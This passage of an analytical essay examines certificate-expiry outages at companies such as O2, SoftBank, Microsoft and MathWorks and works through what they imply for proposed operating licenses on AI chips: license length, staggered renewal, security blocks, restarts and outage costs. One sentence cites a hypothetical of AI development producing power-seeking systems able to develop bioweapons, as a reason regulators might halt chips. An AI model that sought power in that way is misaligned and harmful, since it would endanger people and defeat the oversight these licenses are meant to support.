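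Expired certificates account for at most part of that 7%, if the researchers put them in that category. Certificate expiry is not among the ten most common specific factors the paper lists. The tenth contributed to 5% of incidents, so any single label for expiry contributed to at most 5%. By comparison, a missing alert contributed to 34%. One Azure service owner told Dogga and colleagues that their data showed fewer outages in services with mature certificate management, but the paper gives no figures for this.

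Other studies of Microsoft's services don't separate expiry either. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues, covers severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. According to asatarin's talk on the paper (2023), it examined 152 incidents from May 2021 to May 2022, listed authentication as a separate cause, and excluded incidents without a complete post-mortem. The Teams certificate outage of February 2020 happened before that period. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), which studied a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service, gives an example in which a configuration error replaced a good certificate with an invalid one. A statistic for "certificate faults" would include that case, although nobody had let a certificate expire.

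*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public reports from Atlassian, GitHub, Azure and two Google services, but none of its main failure categories, which include configuration errors and software bugs, is specific to certificates.

Telecom operators must report large outages to regulators. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), written for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, summarizes 188 significant incidents from that year. Faulty software changes contributed to 29 and software bugs to 23. An outage like O2's would probably fall into one of those groups, but the report's discussion of causes does not mention expired certificates, so they could have played a part in anywhere from none to about 50 of the incidents. Portugal's regulator attributed its 2025 incidents mostly to suppliers' failures and accidents or natural events, according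 to *Anacom says security incidents increased by 6% in 2025* (Lisboeta News, 2026), and those categories don't show how many involved expired certificates either.

Incidents also differ greatly in size, which a count doesn't show. Naydenov and colleagues multiply users by hours for each incident and get a total of 1,743 million user-hours for the 188 incidents in 2024. O2's expired-certificate outage in 2018 amounted to at least 425 million line-hours on a similar measure, about a quarter of that total. Expiry could therefore be a rare cause of outages and still account for much of the lost service in a year with an outage that large.

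Companies that sell certificate management publish more alarming numbers. For example, DigiCert's *Certificate Management at 47-day Speed* (2026) reports a survey of IT and security leaders that covers outages from expired certificates. DigiCert sells certificates and tools for managing them, so it gains if customers worry about expiry. A survey that asks only whether a company has ever had such an outage also can't give the failure rate per renewal, even if its sample is random. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails. A company that makes 10,000 renewals then has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and would answer yes even if the other 9,999 succeeded.

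### Shorter lives for web certificates

Web certificates are about to need renewing much more often. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to shorten their maximum lifetime. Of the 30 issuers that took part, 25 voted in favor (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days on March 15, 2027, and to 47 on March 15, 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

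Issuers will also have to check more often that a customer controls a web address. They could previously rely on one check for 398 days, but the limit will eventually be 10 days, according to *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025). Nearly every renewal will then need a new check, which can also fail.

The main argument for the change is that a thief can use a stolen key for less time. This holds only if the owner makes a new key at each renewal, as the security vendor Palo Alto Networks recommends. Omolola and colleagues note that after Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed many servers' keys, some owners got new certificates for the same keys. Palo Alto Networks also argues that automated renewal prevents outages from forgotten certificates.

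TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained in the vote, thought cutting certificate lifetimes from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. In a statement reproduced in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that sites unable to automate might give up encryption. They would have a reason to, since browsers show only a mild warning for an unencrypted site but a full-page warning for one with an expired certificate.

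No major outage in 2026 is known to have resulted from the 200-day limit, but there has been little time for one. The first certificates issued under the limit expired around October 1, and a 398-day certificate issued on March 14, the day before the change, is valid until April 2027.

### How automated renewal works, and what it misses

With Let's Encrypt, a small program on the web server typically does the renewal:

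1. The program runs on a schedule and checks how long the certificate has left.
2. If less than 30 days remain, it contacts the issuer through a standard protocol called ACME and proves that it controls the web address.
3. The issuer sends a new certificate. The program installs it and has the server load it.
4. If anything fails, the program tries again on its next run.

A program that runs daily therefore has about 30 chances to succeed. This is why a halt at Let's Encrypt on May 8, 2026 did little harm. A fault in one of its own certificates stopped it from issuing new ones for almost two and a half hours, but existing certificates kept working, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026).

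Many machines cannot run a certificate-renewal program. CaptainDNS's *SSL certificate renewal automation* (2026) lists network appliances that people can set up only through a web page, and certificate stores that open only when someone types a password. A renewal program also could not have replaced Ericsson's hard-coded certificate.

Automatic renewal can also stop when a system is already in trouble. Broadcom's *Control plane node certificates expired after failed automatic renewal* describes a product for running telecom networks that renews certificates only if every machine in the group is healthy. One stuck machine halts renewal for the group, and if the certificates then expire, an administrator has to replace them by hand.

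Shorter certificate lifetimes can break renewal settings that used to be safe. Encryption Consulting gives the example of a program set to renew 30 days before expiry, which would try to renew a 45-day certificate after only 15 days. Some software may treat that as an error and skip the renewal without an alert. Let's Encrypt plans to make 45 days its default in February 2028, according to TailwindRG's *Public Sector TLS Trends* (2026), so certificate owners have some time to find such settings.

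Even a certificate issuer can miss a failed renewal. The issuer Certainly let the certificates on two of its own test websites expire on June 8, 2026, and left them expired for 23 days. The incident report by djeffery, *Certainly* (2026), attributes the failure to a change in outside software that the renewal program used. A misconfigured monitoring system then suppressed the alert. Only test sites were affected, but a customer's site could fail in the same way.

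Scheduled renewal doesn't help much when an issuer cancels certificates early. In July 2026, CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told Czech users that the issuer HARICA had broken its own certificate policy. All the server certificates HARICA had issued under their shared scheme between March 27 and July 20 would be canceled on July 25. A program that renews certificates only in their last 30 days would not have replaced a newly issued one in time. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) reports that in April the company canceled a batch of certificates it had issued through ACME, an automated system, so the fault affected only customers who used automation.

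Certificate owners seem to respond faster than they used to. After Heartbleed, it took more than a week for 10% of vulnerable servers to get new certificates. When Let's Encrypt announced in 2020 that it would cancel about three million certificates, Omolola and colleagues found that at least 28% of the owners they tracked acted within a week. They had picked owners who already renewed regularly, though, and Let's Encrypt had emailed everyone affected. The rest may have been relying on a program that didn't detect the problem.

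### More practice or more chances to fail

People who favor short certificate lifetimes expect frequent renewal to make lapses rarer, because owners will automate it and notice quickly if it breaks. Others worry that renewing twelve times a year creates twelve chances for failure. CertObserver's figures allow a rough comparison, assuming owners renew longer certificates about 30 days early and shorter ones after two-thirds of their lifetime.

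| Certificate | Renewals a year | Late share | Late renewals a year per 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a year | 1.0 | 6.0% | 6 |
| 200 days | 2.1 | 6.0% | 13 |
| 90 days | 6.1 | 0.44% | 3 |
| 47 days, as reliable as 90-day ones | 11.8 | 0.44% | 5 |
| 47 days, as unreliable as yearly ones | 11.8 | 6.0% | 71 |

Each renewal of a 90-day certificate is about 14 times less likely to be late than the renewal of a yearly one. But 90-day certificates are renewed six times a year instead of once, so over a year the advantage shrinks to a little more than a factor of two. Most of that advantage disappears with 47-day certificates.

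The 200-day row is worrying for the next few months. Certificates valid for 101 to 200 days had the same 6.0% late share as yearly ones, so owners who keep their old routine would be late twice as often because they face twice as many renewals. But the owners of those certificates in May 2026 had chosen them before the new limit, and may not resemble owners who now have to use them.

The same doubt applies to the 90-day row. Let's Encrypt attracts owners who are willing to automate, and a shorter certificate lifetime won't by itself make a careless owner automate. Frequent renewal seems to reduce lapses when it leads people to automate and increase them otherwise.

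### Separate lapses and shared ones

Late renewals of this kind usually stop one site at a time. For AI chips, a fault at the license issuer could matter more, even if it were very unlikely. Suppose there are a million chips, each renewing its operating license monthly, and one renewal in 100,000 fails. The expected number of separate lapses a year is

1,000,000 × 12 ÷ 100,000 = 120.

Now add a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops every chip. The expected number of chips it stops is

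1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 a year.

The shared fault therefore causes more than 80 times as many lapses on average. Halving the separate failures would prevent 60 lapses a year, while reducing the yearly chance of the shared fault from 1% to 0.9% would prevent an average of 1,000. If each separate lapse lasted a day and the shared one lasted ten, as the activation outage at MathWorks did, the shared fault would cause more than 800 times as much lost running time.

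In 99 years out of 100, only the 120 small lapses would occur, and in the other year all million chips would stop, so no single year would resemble the average. An issuer would have about a 90% chance of getting through its first decade without a general failure, and its record would then look excellent. Ruling out a 1% yearly risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years of observation without a general failure, at one issuer or across many similar ones.

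The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate of one failure in 100,000 renewals. The share of 90-day web certificates renewed late is 0.44%, which is over 400 times higher. At that rate, the million chips would have about 53,000 separate lapses a year, more than the expected losses from the shared fault. The two would be equal at one failure in 1,200 renewals. Owners of expensive chips would surely take more care than the average website owner, so their failure rate is probably lower than that, but no operating record exists to confirm it.

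## What the outages imply for AI chip licenses

Repairs in these outages took from about four and a half hours at SoftBank to 18 days at MathWorks. If only the issuer has failed, a chip keeps running as long as its license outlasts the repair. The protection this gives depends on the length of the license and on how the scheme handles restarts, stolen chips and errors in the scheme itself.

### The single point of failure

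In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its AI chips, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that kill switches "create single points of failure" and calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control." It lists equipment that contains Nvidia's processors, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems.

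Nvidia mainly objects to controls that somebody could use remotely without the owner's knowledge. An operating license is different because the owner knows about it and it involves no "off" signal. But Nvidia's objection to single points of failure applies to licenses too. Nvidia recommends layers of security so that no one weakness can shut a system down. A license adds another condition that must hold before the chip will run, and all chips with the same issuer share that condition, much as SoftBank's switches shared a certificate.

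The list of equipment makes the danger look wider than it would be under most proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes operating licenses mainly for specialized data-center chips. An MRI machine would presumably be exempt, but a hospital that sent its scans to a rented data center for analysis would still depend on licensed chips.

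Foreign buyers also have to consider that a license could be deliberately refused. In RAND's version of the scheme, the chipmaker or a third party, such as the US government, would provide the licenses, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024). A fault or a decision in an American office could then stop a data center in India. CSIS warns that even the milder Chip Security Act could erode trust in American technology if Congress does not calibrate it carefully.

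### Few owners and automatic renewal

Proponents reply that AI chips have unusually capable owners. Petrie, citing the CNAS report, says that large companies own most of the chips and can handle the reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, and that high-end data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that the issuer could approve renewals automatically in normal conditions and keep the power to refuse them.

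Professional staff should miss fewer renewals than the owners of neglected websites. But O2, SoftBank, Microsoft and Google all had professional staff, and the faults that hurt them most were in shared software or shared certificates. The small number of chip owners is a better reason for optimism about chip licenses, because it would make repairs easier. A license issuer could keep an emergency contact at every company it served, whereas Mozilla had to reach millions of browsers whose users it didn't know.

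CNAS compares operating licenses to the product licenses that unlock commercial software, and notes that some hardware already uses such licenses. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses for certain functions of a processor. This precedent is limited because a processor still works when the customer loses an optional function, whereas an AI chip without an operating license would not work at all.

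CNAS also proposes introducing the scheme in stages, starting with exports to places where smuggling is likely, and paying outsiders to look for flaws. It adds that governments need not use the mechanisms as soon as they are built into chips. Until a chip requires a license, a missed renewal can't disable it, but VMware's time limit shows that a check can be activated by accident.

Some newer replies to Nvidia don't defend operating licenses. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, agrees that chips should have no kill switches. It says it supports the Chip Security Act because the act forbids them, although the text doesn't go that far. The center defends a location check, which times a signal to estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. CNAS (2024), in a later report, argues that chip mechanisms vary too much to accept or reject as a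 group, and cites Apple's Secure Enclave as a good one. The Secure Enclave protects the device's owner against thieves and unauthorized software. An operating license has to work against the owner when the owner is a smuggler, so the comparison does little to answer worries about denial of service.

### How long a license has to last

The remaining argument for licenses is that they can last longer than an outage takes to repair, which can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose each license lasts 30 days and a chip gets a replacement on day 20, which leaves a renewal margin of 10 days. If renewals are spread evenly over the calendar, the time left on chips' licenses at any moment is spread evenly between 10 and 30 days.

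If the issuer now goes down, no chip stops for 10 days. After that, the share of chips that have stopped is

(length of outage − renewal margin) ÷ time between renewals.

For an 18-day outage, that is (18 − 10) ÷ 20, or 40%. Every chip will have stopped by day 30.

The table applies the same formula to shorter licenses, each renewed two-thirds of the way through its term. It assumes that chips run continuously without restarting. MathWorks was the only license issuer among these cases, so the other rows only show how long an experienced company needed to repair something else.

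| Outage | Length | Daily licenses: chips stopped | Weekly licenses: chips stopped | 30-day licenses: chips stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, 2018 | 4.4 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Azure Storage, 2013 | 10.3 hours | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| O2, 2018 | 22.7 hours | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | 67 hours | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| MathWorks, 2025, until activation returned | 10.1 days | 100% | 100% | Under 1% |
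| MathWorks, 2025, until full recovery | 17.9 days | 100% | 100% | 40% |

With daily licenses, an ordinary outage at the issuer would cause a widespread chip shutdown. Weekly licenses would outlast most technical faults but not a ransomware attack. With 30-day licenses, an attacker who only flooded the issuer's servers with traffic would have to continue for more than 10 days to stop even one chip.

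No license length helps if the check on the chip is faulty, as VMware's was.

Renewing every overdue license at once after an outage would remove the even spread of expiry dates that limited the damage, leaving the chips more exposed to the next outage. If the issuer normally renewed 50,000 of a million chips a day, an 18-day outage would leave 900,000 overdue. Renewing them all on the same day would give them the same expiry date. The issuer could avoid this by giving them licenses of different lengths.

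### Licenses that share one expiry date

If all the 30-day licenses expire on the same day and all the chips renew 10 days before expiry, an 18-day outage that starts on a random date has a 40% chance of stopping every chip and a 60% chance of stopping none. The average number of stopped chips is the same as before, but they all stop at the same time.

If all licenses renew on the same day, an attacker would take the issuer down just before that day, when every license has 10 days left. All the chips would then stop for the last eight days of the outage. With staggered renewals, the same attack stops each chip for an average of 1.6 days, whenever it starts, because 60% of the chips never stop and the others stop at different times. A shared renewal date therefore makes a well-timed attack five times as damaging.

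### What the longer license costs

The time left on a license keeps an honest owner's chip running through an outage, but it also keeps a diverted (stolen or smuggled) chip running. A chip stolen just after it renews can run for up to 30 days, and the average would be 20 days if thefts happen at random points in the renewal cycle. With daily licenses, the chip would stop within a day. If a new license added its 30 days to the time left on the old one, instead of replacing it, an 18-day outage would stop only 27% of chips, but a diverted chip could run for up to 40 days.

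This matters little for ordinary theft. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts around three years, so 30 days is less than 3% of its working life. Few smugglers would buy expensive chips to use them for a month.

A license long enough to keep chips running through an outage like the one caused by the MathWorks attack would be much too long for a regulator who needed to stop them within a week. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) gives the example of an AI company discovering that a common way of developing AI leads to power-seeking systems that can develop bioweapons. If the regulator responded by refusing all renewals, no chip would stop for 10 days, and half would still be running on day 20. Chips would stop on the same schedule if the issuer failed, because in both cases they stop receiving renewals.

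An issuer could set different license lengths for different owners. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licensing for exports to countries where theft or re-export is more likely. Short licenses there and long ones elsewhere would limit smuggling with less risk of outages for most owners, but honest companies in those countries would suffer most of the outages. That would give them a good reason to buy chips from somebody else.

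A milder penalty for lacking a valid license would reduce the harm from an outage without lengthening the license. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a chip without a license could run at reduced capacity or lose only one ability, such as fast memory transfers. A designer might choose to disable the fast links between chips, since training a large AI system requires many chips to exchange data. An honest owner could then keep running smaller jobs on single chips. But developers are learning to train with much slower links. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth a hundredfold with comparable results, so losing the fast links might not hinder a smuggler much.

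### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's 2024 design puts the license check in firmware, where a skilled attacker might defeat it at a single point. The 2025 design builds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into the chip itself. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as routing data left or right, and stops performing it when the block's allowance reaches zero. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

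This is good protection against smugglers, but it makes accidental stops more likely, because the chip works only if all its blocks do. Suppose each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly refusing. Each chip then has about a 1% chance per year of a false stop. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would have about 100 false stops a year, or one every three or four days, and each could interrupt a training job that uses the whole cluster. If the chance per block were one in a billion, the cluster would have about one false stop every ten years. These failure rates are invented to illustrate how reliable each block would need to be. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about tamper sensors, whose false alarms can be rare on any one chip and still disrupt a large cluster.

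Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects the methods that chip designers already use for other circuits to limit the risk. Those methods are well tried, but any logical error they missed would be in every chip of that design, and a firmware patch might not be able to fix it.

Petrie also wants each chip to have several kinds of security block, so that one weakness can't unlock the whole chip. Every kind has to approve, so a flaw in any one of them stops the chip. If each of three kinds had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chip would have about a 3% chance of being stopped. This is nearly the reverse of SoftBank's use of a second supplier, whose switches were there to take over if the first kind failed.

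False alarms can permanently disable a chip, not just stop it for a few days. Petrie suggests that blocks could reset their allowance if they detect a voltage glitch, a common way of attacking chips, but a fault in the building's power supply might look similar. O'Gara and colleagues list blowing the chip's fuses and physically fracturing it among the responses to tampering, and renewing the license would not restore the chip after either.

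### Lost networks and destroyed keys

Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, so that if chips lose contact with the issuer, their owners have time to restore the connection another way. Requests and licenses could travel by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. Each chip would send about 10 kilobytes, so the requests from 10,000 chips would total about 100 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

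These remedies would probably deal with a cut cable or a failed network, but they wouldn't have helped during the attack on MathWorks, where the issuer's own systems were the problem. A satellite link doesn't help when engineers have shut down the license server for inspection. The owner then needs a second site that can sign licenses, with separate computers, staff and accounts. The separation would have to be strong enough that intruders who had spent a month inside the main issuer's systems, as they apparently did at MathWorks, couldn't also have entered the backup.

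Destroyed signing keys would be worse than a lost network. If an attacker deleted every copy, chips would stop as their allowances ran out and could never start again. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, holding the keys in specialized hardware, and strictly controlling access to the buildings. None of the outages involved a destroyed key. The nearest comparison is from 2019, when Mozilla retrieved its root key and still released the first fix in under nine hours. An issuer that had practiced retrieving a backup might therefore need hours, which even a short renewal margin would cover.

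Every backup is another copy that someone could steal. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the chip's wiring. This prevents tampering, but it also prevents the issuer from replacing the key after a theft, which a firmware update could do in the 2024 design. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key.

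The number of parties that must sign a license renewal greatly affects how often renewals fail. Suppose there are three parties, and each is unavailable on 1% of days, independently of the others. If all three must sign, renewals fail on about 3% of days, or 11 days a year. If any two are enough, renewals fail on about one day every nine years. The second figure is too optimistic if the three parties use the same software, since one bug could stop them all.

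### What happens after a power cut

A long license protects a chip only while the chip stays on. Petrie's 2025 design, like the 2024 one, discards the remaining allowance when a chip loses power, so a power cut at a data center could leave every chip there needing a new license.

After a power cut, a chip in the 2024 design can load a stored license and keep working, but a chip in the 2025 main design stays idle until the issuer responds. In the 2025 design, each block generates a new random number, and the issuer signs a license for that number alone. This prevents anyone from reusing an old license, without the block having to keep a record of the ones it has used. It also means nobody can prepare a license in advance, because nobody knows the number until the block generates it.

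If the issuer is working, the wait depends on how fast it can sign licenses. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, or about 23,000 licenses a second. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips could get its 10 million licenses in seven minutes if the issuer were serving no one else. With 30-day licenses renewed on day 20, the normal load would be only 580 a second. An issuer built for that load would need almost five hours to issue the same 10 million licenses, and a regional power failure could affect several data centers at once. Longer licenses save the issuer work on normal days but leave it less prepared for a blackout, unless it pays for capacity that it rarely uses.

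Ordinary restarts also weaken the 10-day margin. For one type of block, Petrie budgets roughly 100 licenses over five years on a monthly schedule. Monthly renewals would use 60, leaving about 40 for restarts, or one every six or seven weeks. If chips restarted at that rate at random times, about 18% of them would restart during a nine-day issuer outage and stay idle until it ended, even though the outage is shorter than the margin.

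A chip could keep its allowance through a power cut if it had memory that it could rewrite and its owner couldn't, but Petrie doesn't assume that current chips have this. A small battery could instead keep the security blocks powered, though that might be hard with thousands of them scattered through the chip. Petrie also sketches a block that uses a counter instead of a random number. The issuer could predict the counter's next value, so it could presumably sign licenses in advance to be stored. But the stored licenses wouldn't be enough to restart a chip that also contained blocks using random numbers.

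### Storing licenses without hoarding them

Stored licenses would solve most of these problems for honest owners, but they would also work after a halt. An owner with enough licenses to keep running through a 60-day outage can also ignore a halt for 60 days, and no storage limit can allow the first without allowing the second.

The 2024 licenses make this harder because they allow a set number of clock cycles and contain no date. An owner could save a license for years, and the regulator could not cancel it remotely.

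The proof of use that Petrie proposes against hoarding would be an attestation, a report that the chip signs with its own private key. Requiring one would make renewal also depend on the manufacturer's list of keys, which is needed to check the reports. If that list were unavailable, an honest owner could be refused renewal. A company with spare chips would also have trouble, because it would have an innocent reason for not using their licenses.

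A better compromise might be for each chip to store several short licenses, such as five of one day each, for use only after a restart. The owner could then get through five power cuts while the issuer was working normally, and a smuggler would gain at most five days. These licenses would not cover a restart early in an 18-day outage, but the issuer could decide how many extra days to risk. Short licenses would work in the 2024 design, though each might use up one of the chip's few spare memory bits.

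A custodian could instead hold the reserve and release it after confirming that the issuer was down and had not refused to issue licenses. The custodian would need to be independent of the issuer and still obey a genuine halt. In the 2025 main design, it would also have to hold a signing key, because there would be no finished licenses to store. It would then be a second issuer, with the same risks of theft.

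### What a stopped day costs

Rental prices for AI chips vary by model, contract and month, so take $3 an hour as a round assumption. A chip that stops for a day then loses $72 of computing, and a data center with 10,000 chips loses $720,000. Each extra dollar on the hourly price adds $24 per chip per day. For an 18-day issuer outage without any restarts, the loss at that data center would be:

| Licenses | Chip-days lost | Cost at $3 an hour |
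|---|---|---|
| 30-day, staggered | 16,000 | $1.2 million |
| 30-day, one shared expiry date, attacker picks the worst moment | 80,000 | $5.8 million |
| Daily, staggered | 173,000 | $12.5 million |

Even a general failure seems to cost little when averaged over many years. The earlier assumption was a 1% chance each year that all of a million chips stop. If they stopped for 10 days and each chip rented for $3 an hour, the stoppage would cost $720 million. The expected cost would be $7.2 million a year, or $7.20 per chip, while a chip rented all year would bring in about $26,000. On these numbers, proponents can fairly say that outages would add very little to the average cost of computing.

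The rental price is a reasonable measure of the loss when one company's chips stop, because that company can rent others. But critics are worried about every licensed chip stopping together. There would then be few others to rent, and a hospital or bank that depends on the chips may lose far more than the average of $72 per chip. The estimate also leaves out the work of restarting interrupted jobs. Other factors reduce the loss, since some of the stopped chips would have been idle anyway and a stopped chip uses less electricity.

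### Requirements that follow from the cases

An issuer should stagger license expiry dates, both across owners and among the chips in one building, to avoid a worldwide failure like Azure Storage's. A missed renewal would then stop only a few machines at first, giving staff time to react. The issuer also needs a plan to stagger the dates again after an outage.

Owners need to be able to see when each chip will stop working, which SoftBank could not do for its switches. They should track the allowance left on every chip, plus any licenses stored on it, and set an alarm for when the total falls below the normal renewal margin. A record of renewals is not enough, as Azure's storage team found in 2013. Owners have no reason to publish these figures, since an attacker could use them to time an attack.

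Testing with future dates would have revealed the Ericsson and VMware faults, but it wouldn't test the expiry of a license measured in clock cycles, because changing the date doesn't affect the meter. Testers should instead give some chips a very small allowance of cycles, let them run out, and then try restarts, renewals and a change of signing key. An owner could also keep a few working chips on licenses several days shorter than the rest, so that a fault in renewal would stop those chips first.

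A repair must be able to reach a chip that has no valid license. To avoid the problem that reset Chromecasts had, such a chip should still start up far enough to accept new licenses and firmware, even if it refuses all other work. Delivering those files should not depend on the same servers, certificates or sign-in system as ordinary renewal.

Security rules could also block the repair that worked best in 2018, SoftBank's return to an older version of its software. Petrie's 2024 design needs to prevent such rollbacks, because an owner could otherwise install old firmware with no license check. CNAS would go further and have chips refuse to run without up-to-date firmware. The manufacturer would have to sign and distribute the last working version under a new version number. That can be quick if the manufacturer has prepared and tested the release in advance, but an operator could no longer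 roll back on its own in an afternoon, as SoftBank did.

The issuer also needs a safeguard against wrongly refusing renewals. With 30-day licenses renewed on day 20, a fault as long as Microsoft's 20-hour validation error of 2007 would lead the issuer to wrongly refuse about 4% of chips. None would stop working, provided that a refusal left the current license running and the owner applied again the next day. The 10 days left on the license would give the owner time to ask a person to review the refusal, but would also let a smuggler keep using a refused chip for that long.

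Mass refusals need a separate safeguard. If an issuer that normally refuses ten chips a day refuses 10,000, the most likely cause is a fault, and its software should hold those refusals until someone has checked them. The software could not distinguish such a fault from a real emergency halt. The issuer could require two or more senior officials to approve any refusal on that scale, but the time needed to reach them would delay a real halt.
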